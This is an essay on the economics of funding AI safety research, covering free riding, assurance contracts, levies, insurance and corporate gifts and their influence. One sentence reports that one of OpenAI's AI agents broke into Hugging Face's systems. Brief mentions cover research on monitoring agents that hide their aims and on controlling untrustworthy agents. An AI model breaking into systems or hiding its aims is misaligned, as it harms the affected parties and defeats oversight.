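Fear also motivates only people who think the danger is real. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups, and the people most willing to build a risky technology are likely to be those who worry about it least. Greater fear might not increase safety spending much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who argue that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

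### How much spending would be right

Jones estimates what a whole society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI if it counted only the lives of people already alive. He was partly inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In his formula, the right share of income *s* satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

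where δ is the risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for *v*, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

His main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He assumes that the risk over the decade is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The recommended spending would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, but it would still be worthwhile because the total value of everybody's lives is so large.

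Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In another third, the best level was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Starting from his main assumptions, the best level also falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

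The estimate's weakest assumption is about effectiveness, since nobody knows how much any amount of spending would reduce AI risk. The assumed level of risk is easier to defend, as Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In simulations that allowed risks of up to 10%, the best level of spending averaged 20.7% of GDP. Giving some weight to future generations would also raise the best level of spending.

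One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, nearly a third of what the country spent on all R&D in 2023. Researchers could hardly spend that much on AI safety right away, and Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the risk, including slower development, not only research. But even if his figure is 100 times too high, the correct one would be $2.9 billion a year, nearly 400 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

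Jones calculates what a single decision-maker would choose on behalf of everyone. No AI company is in that position, and he concludes that the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

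## Free riding among possible donors, and agreements that overcome it

Several AI companies may want the same piece of safety research and still leave it unfunded, because each would rather have the others pay. Suppose an open study costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five AI companies and 200 to everyone else. A company that funded the study by itself would spend 100 to gain 30. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay 20 and come out 10 ahead. But a company would come out 30 ahead if the other four paid for the whole study.

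| Who pays | Gain to each company that pays | Gain to each company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One company pays 100 | −70 | 30 |
| Three companies pay 33.3 each | −3.3 | 30 |
| Four companies pay 25 each | 5 | 30 |
| All five pay 20 each | 10 | |

A company that benefits from the study without paying is free riding. If two of the five companies try this, the other three would each have to pay 33.3 of the study's cost of 100. The study is worth only 30 to each of them, so they don't pay either. Because the companies couldn't agree on how to divide the cost, the public loses a benefit of 200.

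### How one gift displaces another

A single study either happens or doesn't, but a donor to a research fund can give any amount. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed donors who each decide how much to give while taking the other gifts as fixed. If donor *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ and the others give *G*₋ᵢ in total, donor *i* brings the fund up to

$$G = \max\{f_i(w_i + G_{-i}),\ G_{-i}\}$$

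where *f*ᵢ is the amount of research the donor would buy if its wealth were *w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ. The donor treats other people's gifts like extra money of its own. It wants somewhat more research as a result, but it also keeps more money for itself by giving less.

Suppose two companies have $90 million each, and each wants to maximize the money it keeps multiplied by the total given to a shared research fund. Each then wants the fund to equal half the sum of its own wealth and the other's gift. They end up giving $30 million each, because the resulting $60 million is half the sum of $90 million and $30 million. Both would be better off giving $45 million each, but neither will do so unless the other does. With five such companies, the gifts would total $75 million, while the best total for them would be $225 million.

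The same two companies show what happens when somebody else adds money. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Company A gives | Company B gives | Government gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 moves from A's wealth to B's | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Government taxes each company 15 and gives 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Government gives 30 from other people's taxes | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
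| Government taxes each company 45 and gives 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

A small tax on the companies adds nothing to research funding, because they cut their gifts by the amount they paid. A grant from other people's taxes adds $10 million to research funding for every $30 million granted, and a charitable foundation's gift would have the same effect. A large tax on the companies does increase research funding, because they have no gifts left to cut.

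Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that moving money between donors leaves the total given unchanged only if the same donors keep giving. Moving money from those who give nothing to a donor can raise the total. It can even leave those who gave nothing better off, if the donor spends enough of the money on research they value.

These results assume that donors care only about how much research happens, not about who pays for it. Bernheim (1986) concluded that this assumption has "untenable implications". Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, pointed out that it also implies the share of people who give will shrink towards zero as a group grows, which is not how charity works. An AI company that gives partly for publicity won't cut its gift by a dollar for each dollar a government gives, because the government's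 gift brings the company no publicity. Barbieri and Malueg show that even without such motives, displacement can be less or more than one for one when donors don't know how much the others value the good.

Outside money can also attract gifts. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university that was raising money towards a fixed goal. Contributions were nearly six times as high when the university announced that it already had 67% of the goal as when it announced that it had 10%. A gift that brings a project within reach seems to affect other donors quite differently from one that adds to a fund with no target. So a foundation worried about displacing other gifts has a reason to fund particular projects that need a known sum.

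### Whether the leading AI companies are few and unequal enough

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better at providing shared goods than large ones, especially if one member gains so much that it will pay alone. Suppose the study is worth 110 to one AI company and 10 to each of the other four. The industry's total gain is still 150, but now the large company pays the whole 100 and the study goes ahead. After paying, the large company is 10 better off, the same as each small company, which pays nothing. Olson also noticed this tendency for small members to benefit while a large one pays.

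There are few leading AI companies, so each can see what the others fund, and a refusal to contribute would be hard to hide. They fit the other half of Olson's argument less well. Alphabet is much larger than Anthropic, but a company's gain from a safety study depends on its AI sales and on what it would lose in an accident, not on its overall size. No company seems likely to receive two thirds of the industry's gain from a typical study, so equal shares of 30 are probably more realistic than one share of 110.

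A small group can more easily fund cheap studies. If the study cost 25, any of the five equal companies would profit by paying for it alone, but each would still prefer that another did. Suppose they decide separately, and each is equally likely to pay. A company that pays gains 5 for certain. Waiting is just as good if there is a one in six chance that at least one of the other four will pay, because the study is worth 30 to each company and a sixth of 30 is also 5. For the two choices to be equally good, each company must pay only about 4.5% of the time, which leaves an 80% chance that nobody pays. Real companies can talk to each other, so their odds should be better, but they still have to agree on who will pay.

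### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river. A resident may refuse to help because he hopes the others will build it anyway. But even a resident who would never take advantage of his neighbours won't work on a dike that is going to stop at three feet.

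An assurance contract removes the fear of contributing to a study that never goes ahead. Each of the five AI companies pledges 20, and the organiser collects the money only if all five sign. No company can free ride, because the study can't go ahead without every company's pledge. If the other four have signed, a company gains 10 by signing and nothing by refusing.

The contract can still fail if a company expects another to refuse. It would then expect its own signature to make no difference, and the time its lawyers and directors would spend gives it a reason not to sign. The five companies can answer yes or no in 32 combinations. In 27 of these, no company would gain by changing only its own answer, but the study goes ahead in just one of the 27.

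Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, paid to signers if the target is missed. For example, the organiser might promise to pay each signer 2 if fewer than five sign.

| A company's choice | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 30 − 20 = 10 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now what economists call a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the others do. All five companies should sign, so the organiser never pays the bonus. The bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the trouble of signing. It shouldn't be very large, because above 12.5 the companies could do better by arranging for one of them to refuse and sharing the bonuses paid to the other four.

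This result depends on requiring every company to sign. If the organiser asks for only four pledges of 25, a company that expects the other four to sign will refuse and gain 30 instead of 5. In the stable outcomes of Tabarrok's model, the study still happens, with four companies paying and one free riding, but signing is no longer always the best choice. If all five must sign, however, a single company that values the study at only 15 will refuse to pay 20 and so stop the study.

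The contract is much harder to design when the organiser doesn't know how much each company values the result. In one of Tabarrok's examples, many people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. An organiser who wants the most profit then requires about half of them to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. The bonus also has to be about as large as the price. In another example, where valuations cluster more closely around the average, the chance of success is above 99%.

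The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to hide how much they want a public good, and that markets therefore can't provide the right amount. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents the refund bonus as a challenge to that conclusion. The bonus answers only part of Samuelson's argument, because the 1998 paper covers how to get people to contribute, not how to find out what they want. A LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. That objection is weaker for shared AI research, since an organiser could approach five AI companies one by one, but the companies would still have a reason to understate their interest.

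### What experiments have found

People do respond to refund bonuses. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) found that participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts, with some systematic departures. A later experiment, reported in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), resembled a fundraising website. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and could watch the pledges come in. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, but its combined worth to the group was always well above the cost.

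| Rule if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% on every pledge | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Without a bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed, apparently because students took a slow start as a sign that others were free riding. In failed projects, about two students in ten gave nothing when there was no bonus, and fewer than one in ten when there was one. The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but rewarding only early pledges cost less. About a third of projects still failed under the best rule, even though every project was worth funding.

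The newest experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closer to a bargain among companies. A buyer needed several owners to sell, and owners who held out could earn more. In the second half of the sessions, groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often with a bonus as without one.

Refunds without a bonus raise contributions much less. List and Lucking-Reiley found that promising a refund raised contributions by about 20%. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) found that contributions were only slightly higher when participants were refunded automatically after a failure than when they couldn't get a refund.

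This is good evidence that the bonus changes how people behave when small sums are at stake. The students in the 2021 experiment earned about $26 each. AI companies would be bargaining over millions with competitors they know well, and might refuse in order to hurt a rival or get better terms. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the same idea to a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large future profits. The promise binds only if all competitors have signed. In their model, the winner's level of safety is

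$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the winner's lead, *e* measures how bad a company thinks it would be for a rival to win, compared with a disaster, and λ is the factor by which the promise reduces that fear. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the winner's safety level is 25% without a promise. If companies pledge half of the prize to causes they like nearly as much as their own profits, λ could fall to 0.56, and safety would rise to 45%. The companies would have less to lose by coming second, so they would take more care. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

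### Matching grants

A matching grant lowers the price of giving. Suppose the government pays 3 for every 1 that AI companies put towards the five-company study. A single company could then fund the study for 25 and gain 30, while the government would spend 75 on something worth 200 to the public. With a match of 2 for 1, the company would have to pay 33.3, which is more than it would gain. Even at 3 for 1, as with the cheap study, each company would rather another company paid. The government can avoid this by offering the match only if all five sign.

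Matching also displaces less private giving than a grant does. In the two-company example, a grant of $30 million raised the total from $60 million to $70 million. If the government instead promises 50 cents for every dollar the companies give, each company still gives $30 million. The government again spends $30 million, but the total reaches $90 million. The companies have less reason to cut their gifts because they would also lose matching money.

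Companies could also subsidise each other's gifts. Faias and colleagues report a result by the economist Hal Varian that two donors can both gain this way. If each of the two companies agrees to pay half of whatever the other gives, a dollar of research costs each of them 50 cents, and they choose a total of $90 million, the best amount for the two of them together. They would need an enforceable agreement, since each would prefer to receive the subsidy without paying one.

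### Compulsory levies

A law that charged each of the five companies 20 would leave them all 10 better off, without their having to negotiate pledges. Companies may therefore support a levy on themselves even if they would never pay the same amount voluntarily.

Farmers have worked this way for decades. Australian grain growers pay a compulsory research levy of about 1% of the value of most crops, and the government adds public money up to a limit. Around 2010, Australia's farm research corporations published evaluations that put the benefits of their projects at roughly $10 for every dollar over 25 years, though the corporations had an interest in a high figure. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic adviser, concluded in 2011 that a significant part of the public money had paid for research that farmers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. This is displacement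 again, but of levies rather than gifts.

Grain growers are also easier to bring together than AI companies. A farmer loses very little when a neighbour grows better wheat, because both sell into a huge market, but an AI company may lose customers if a levy pays for research that improves a rival's model.

A flat levy can raise money without making anyone more careful. An American fund for the victims of oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance at preventing accidents unless they are paired with strict regulation.

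### Insurance that pays for research

Trout would use compulsory insurance to make AI companies or their insurers jointly fund safety research. The law would require the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. It would bar them from buying this cover from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to correct their parent company's mistakes.

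Insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover for a risk with no record of past losses. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not form one, the government would force ordinary insurers to offer the cover through a joint association.

Either organisation would probably be the only seller. If several insurers compete, one that pays for safety research may lose customers to a rival that did not pay and can now charge less. A mutual that insures all five companies in the example would count the full gain of 150, if it came from fewer insured accidents, so it would pay 100 for the study. In Trout's words, the law would be "forcing buy-in to a joint venture on safety R&D".

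Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. Their mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to the institute and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but notes that federal regulators could still withdraw a plant's licence.

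The sums could be substantial. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest premiums of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for smaller policies. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost a company $200 million a year. If five companies paid that and the insurer spent 5% of the total on research, the research budget would be $50 million a year. The 5% is only a guess, and a mutual that spent nothing on research would still satisfy the law.

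The limit on payouts weakens the insurer's reason to do research. In the earlier example, halving a company's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster was worth $500 million a year to the public, but an insurer liable for at most $2 billion would save only $1 million a year. Trout expects that, above some level of damage, a higher limit would hardly change how much effort insurers and companies put in. That is plausible for inspections, but less so for an expensive research project, because an insurer can compare its cost directly with the claims it expects to avoid.

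Liability law also matters. If courts ask only whether a company followed normal industry practice, a single insurer may prefer to keep that standard low and avoid research that would raise it. Trout therefore favours making companies pay for the harm they cause even if they were not negligent.

### Who decides, and who escapes payment

Equal payments are fair only if companies benefit equally. A company that values the study at 12 would lose 8 under a levy of 20, and every company has a reason to tell the government that it would lose too. A levy could instead be based on revenue or computing power, which are easier to check, but neither is a good measure of what a company gains from safety research. The levy would also need to raise more than the gifts it displaces, and large companies would have the money and the motive to lobby against a rate that high.

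If the companies that pay also choose the research, they will tend to pick work that improves their products, such as training from human feedback. If a government agency chooses, it will have little expertise to draw on, since most of the relevant experts work for the companies. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators do. But Trout concedes that insurers wouldn't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. Insurers would be more likely to fund dangerous-capability evaluations or methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents. Alignment theory, which companies already neglect, would still need another source of money.

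Foreign companies wouldn't pay a national levy, but they could still read the published results for free. If one of the five companies is abroad, the other four pay 25 each and still gain. If two are abroad, the remaining three pay 33.3 each and lose, so they would probably oppose the levy. The government could cover their combined loss of about 10 from general taxation, which is far less than the 200 the public gains. Free riding by foreign companies also does less harm in safety research than in most other fields, because a foreign developer that uses the results becomes less likely to cause a disaster that crosses borders.

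*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that would arrange deals in which AI companies share computers, data or technical discoveries. The broker would charge a fee and spend it on alignment research. Companies in any country could choose to pay the fee, and would do so as long as it was lower than the cost of finding partners, writing contracts and checking compliance themselves.

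The deals would also speed up AI development, so the fee would have to fund enough research to offset the extra danger. Kapelko's calculations show that the scheme fails if too much of this research also makes AI more capable, and that arranging more deals doesn't help in that case. The broker would need to choose projects that correlate only weakly with general ability, using measurements like those of Ren and colleagues.

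## What corporate gifts to AI research pay for, and what they buy

The leading AI companies have announced several gifts to outside safety research since 2023. Most are contributions to joint funds, and no known amount is above about $10 million.

| Date | Donors and programme | Amount | Who runs the selection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors, to the AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in all | The Meridian Institute until 2025, then the companies' own association | First round covered only released models |
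| February 2026 | OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | UK AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £1 million per project |
| By February 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to the Alignment Project | Not published | UK AI Security Institute | Same |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Google.org and three partners, for multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million in all | The funders jointly | Non-profit recipients, no lobbying |
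| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, for research on open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | The company | Credits for its own product |

### What the money pays for

The AI Safety Fund is the oldest of these programmes. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *AI Safety Fund* states the fund's total but not how much of it the companies gave. The other donors include the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

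For its first round of grants, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited particular researchers to develop tests of what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This excluded models that companies were still testing or using internally, even though some serious accidents might begin with those models.

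The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, or roughly $450,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a monitor for AI agents that hide their aims, a detector for disguised biological threats, and a comparison of how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The fund chose the 11 from over 100 proposals and announced them in December 2025, about a year after the call for proposals.

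OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which supports some 60 projects in eight countries. The gift is enough to pay for about 12 of them at the average grant of £450,000. The projects' subjects include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, so some of the money funds the kind of theory that companies rarely publish themselves. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names the other corporate backers but not the amounts they gave.

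OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money lets the institute fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. This is some evidence that the research lacked money rather than ideas, although OpenAI has an interest in making its gift look useful.

It is unclear whether the money will last. In February 2026 the British government expected a second round of grants that summer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A laboratory with only a single gift can't easily hire a doctoral student for four years.

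Google DeepMind's programme deals with what happens when many AI agents from different developers trade, negotiate and communicate. The company's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, tests of the systems agents use to identify each other, and ways to monitor agents. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would neglect this subject.

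The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" in its selection criteria, so applicants also have to show that commercial incentives are unlikely to lead companies to solve the problem. If the funders apply this criterion strictly, the money will go to research that companies would not otherwise do.

Receiving a grant may also cost a university money. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic partner in the programme, limits overheads such as buildings and administration to 10% of its awards. Suppose a $1 million award provides $900,000 for researchers and equipment, and the overheads are 50% of that, or $450,000. The award covers $100,000 of the overheads, so the university has to pay the other $350,000.

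Thinking Machines Lab gives credits for Tinker, its service for adapting AI models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) came shortly after the company released its own open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Research on several of the suggested topics, such as safeguards that still work after a user retrains the model, would help the company answer objections to such releases. But the announcement also invites research on the greatest harm a model could do after release, which might produce results that are unwelcome to the company.

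### Research gifts and other gifts

The known sums are tiny compared with what the companies earn. The comparisons below overstate what each company gave, because they credit the whole of each joint fund to a single company.

| Money for research | Compared with | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift, $7.5 million | OpenAI's 2025 revenue, $13.07 billion | 5 hours |
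| AI Safety Fund, $10 million | Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.286 billion | Under 3 hours |
| Multi-agent programme, $10 million | Alphabet's 2024 revenue, $350 billion | 15 minutes |

OpenAI's sales have grown since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion in November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $7.5 million in about 80 minutes.

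Companies give much larger sums when the gift gets more people to use AI. Anthropic will donate $150 million for a fellowship programme that helps charities use AI (Gamboa, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion, 133 times its gift to the Alignment Project, to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

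The billion includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it may cost OpenAI much less than a billion in cash. Both programmes may do a lot of good, and better cyberdefence protects people who have never used OpenAI's products. But the organisations that receive the help also learn to work with AI and may become paying customers, while a proof about the limits of AI oversight brings in no customers.

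### What companies gain by giving

The timing of the gifts suggests that reputation is one motive. The four companies announced the AI Safety Fund a week before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. British ministers announced the OpenAI and Microsoft gifts as another summit ended in India. OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment came less than two months after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. But a summit is also a natural place to announce international cooperation, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity was the main aim.

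Reputation can also explain why the gifts are small. If a company gets most of the good publicity from being named as a backer, and hardly any more from doubling its contribution, it would join many funds and give little to each. The British government's announcement named Microsoft in its headline but didn't disclose how much the company gave.

OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that today's main approaches to alignment may fail as AI advances, so outsiders should explore ideas its own researchers aren't pursuing. This is Arrow's argument for trying many lines of research at once. It makes sense for a company whose own methods might be wrong, and giving £5.6 million is a cheap way to broaden the search.

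But OpenAI could have read the published results without donating, so wanting the ideas is a reason to pay only if the research wouldn't happen otherwise or if donors learn about it sooner. A donation also doesn't build absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside research, which a company gets by doing its own research.

Recruitment is a plausible motive for some gifts. Google's PhD fellowships pair students with mentors from the company, who can learn which students they would like to hire. Contributing to a government fund helps much less with recruiting, because the government chooses and deals with the recipients. Companies don't publish how many of their grant recipients they later hire, so the evidence for this motive is mostly that it fits how some programmes work.

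Tax explains very little. An American company can deduct charitable gifts from its taxable profit, so a gift of $7.5 million would save at most about $1.6 million at the federal rate of 21%. Spending the same amount on its own research would usually save as much. Since 2026, companies can deduct only the part of their total giving that exceeds 1% of taxable income. OpenAI's costs were so far above its revenue in 2025 that it probably had little profit to tax.

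### Gifts and political influence

Economists have better evidence on political motives, though it comes from other industries. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied the charitable foundations of large American companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. This giving fell for a while after the member left Congress. The companies' open political donations, made through political action committees, followed the same pattern.

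Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times what companies give through political action committees and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. Voters can look up the committees' donations but can't easily tell which gifts to a museum or food bank had a political purpose.

A gift can also affect what regulators hear. American agencies publish draft rules and invite comments from anyone, and they may treat a non-profit's comment as independent of industry. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with corporate donations. Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments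 were. When non-profits that had recently received a company's donations commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

The recipients may have sincerely believed what they said. A company can fund groups that already agree with it, giving them the money to speak up. Even then, an official who counts the company and the charity as two independent voices is misled.

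There is no comparable study of AI companies. Their gifts to researchers are too few for the first method, which needs many charities in many districts. The second method is more relevant, because AI rules are technical and officials rely on a few outside experts. The multi-agent programme forbids recipients to use its money for lobbying, but a laboratory that receives money for its experiments can still use other funds to send comments to a regulator. It may also hesitate to offend a donor whose support it hopes to renew.

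### The objection to corporate giving

The economist Milton Friedman objected to corporate charity for a different reason. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for a company's owners. Managers who give away money without benefiting the business are in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected them. The owners could have taken the money as profit and chosen their own charities.

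Friedman accepted corporate gifts that help the business, such as spending to improve a town where the company needs to recruit workers. He thought self-interest justified them, though he disliked calling them social responsibility. By his standard, OpenAI could make a gift that improves its reputation but shouldn't make one that helps only the public.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010) that Friedman's objection applies to only some corporate giving. Managers may spend the owners' money on causes they personally like, as he feared. But a gift may also correct a manager's excessive concern with this year's profits. Sometimes investors, customers or employees want the company to do good on their behalf and will accept lower returns, higher prices or lower pay in exchange. Bénabou and Tirole call this last kind of giving delegated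 philanthropy.

It makes sense for shareholders to delegate their giving to a company when it can do something they can't do as well themselves. Suppose 100,000 shareholders would each give $50 to AI safety research. Few of them could judge a proposal on interpretability, and finding one would take more effort than a $50 gift justifies. An AI company employs people who can judge such proposals, and it may also be able to give the researchers access to a model. But if the company only sends a cheque to a well-known fund, the shareholders could have done that themselves.

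Friedman's objection is also weaker for companies that tell investors about their aims in advance. He accepted that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, so their investors have little reason to complain when the companies spend some money on that purpose. Neither argument establishes how much a company should give, and a very small gift can satisfy both.

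### Whether funding changes the findings

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard measures of study quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, didn't explain the difference.

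A sponsor can get such results without falsifying anything. It can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, measure the outcome on which the drug does best, or leave disappointing results unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) checked 74 trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the figure was 51% by the regulator's assessment.

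AI companies could influence safety research in similar ways. They might pay for tests that their models are likely to pass, or for benchmarks on which scores rise with general ability anyway. But the drug figures don't directly apply to the gifts in the table, because drug companies often design the trials they sponsor and control the data. OpenAI doesn't own the Alignment Project's data or choose its researchers, so I expect any bias there to be smaller.

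The tobacco industry is the best-known case of a business that used research money to protect itself. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argue that both industries fund academics to look socially responsible, to influence universities and research questions, and to find researchers who might be useful to them. They also checked who funded computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies.

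That figure measures only how common the funding is. Much of the money presumably paid for work on subjects such as databases or computer vision, where the companies had no awkward conclusion to avoid. Unlike Barnes and Bero, Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. The tobacco companies were also disputing a specific fact that threatened their whole business, while AI companies' own leaders often say in public that AI is dangerous. So the comparison with tobacco is a good reason to look for bias in AI research, but it doesn't establish that there is any.

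One part of the tobacco story applies more directly. From 1954, American cigarette makers funded research through a body with its own board of outside scientists. Much of the research was sound, but a good deal of it was about the general biology of disease rather than whether smoking caused it. If a donor chooses the topics, independent reviewers can pick the best proposals and still leave out the most important question.

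### Which safeguards the AI funds have

The Alignment Project has the strongest protection against donor influence, because a government institute chooses the projects and many donors share the cost. Its separation from companies isn't complete, though. Its advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI is also giving money to a programme run by the AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's models. There is no sign that these ties have affected a grant or a test, but a rule that kept company directors off the advisory board would have few drawbacks.

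The AI Safety Fund lost some of its independence by accident when the Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the donors' own association, has managed the fund since then and so controls money for testing the donors' models. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

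Google DeepMind is one of the funders that consider applications to the multi-agent programme, and each funder can attach extra conditions to the projects it supports. The call for proposals grew out of three papers, one of them from Google DeepMind, and researchers who think the call's whole approach is wrong may find it hard to fit their work in. But Schmidt Sciences normally leaves ownership of the results with the researchers, which makes it difficult for a donor to suppress them.

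Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects one year at a time and bases renewal on progress. This lets a funder stop funding a project that fails. If a company made the renewal decisions, it would also gain some power over researchers, because a laboratory with six months of salaries left can't ignore what its donor thinks. A donor that wants credible results could pay for the full period in advance, let outsiders set the topics as well as choose the projects, and promise in writing not to review papers before publication. A company that didn't want to interfere would give up almost nothing by making these commitments.

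### Charity paid for with AI shares

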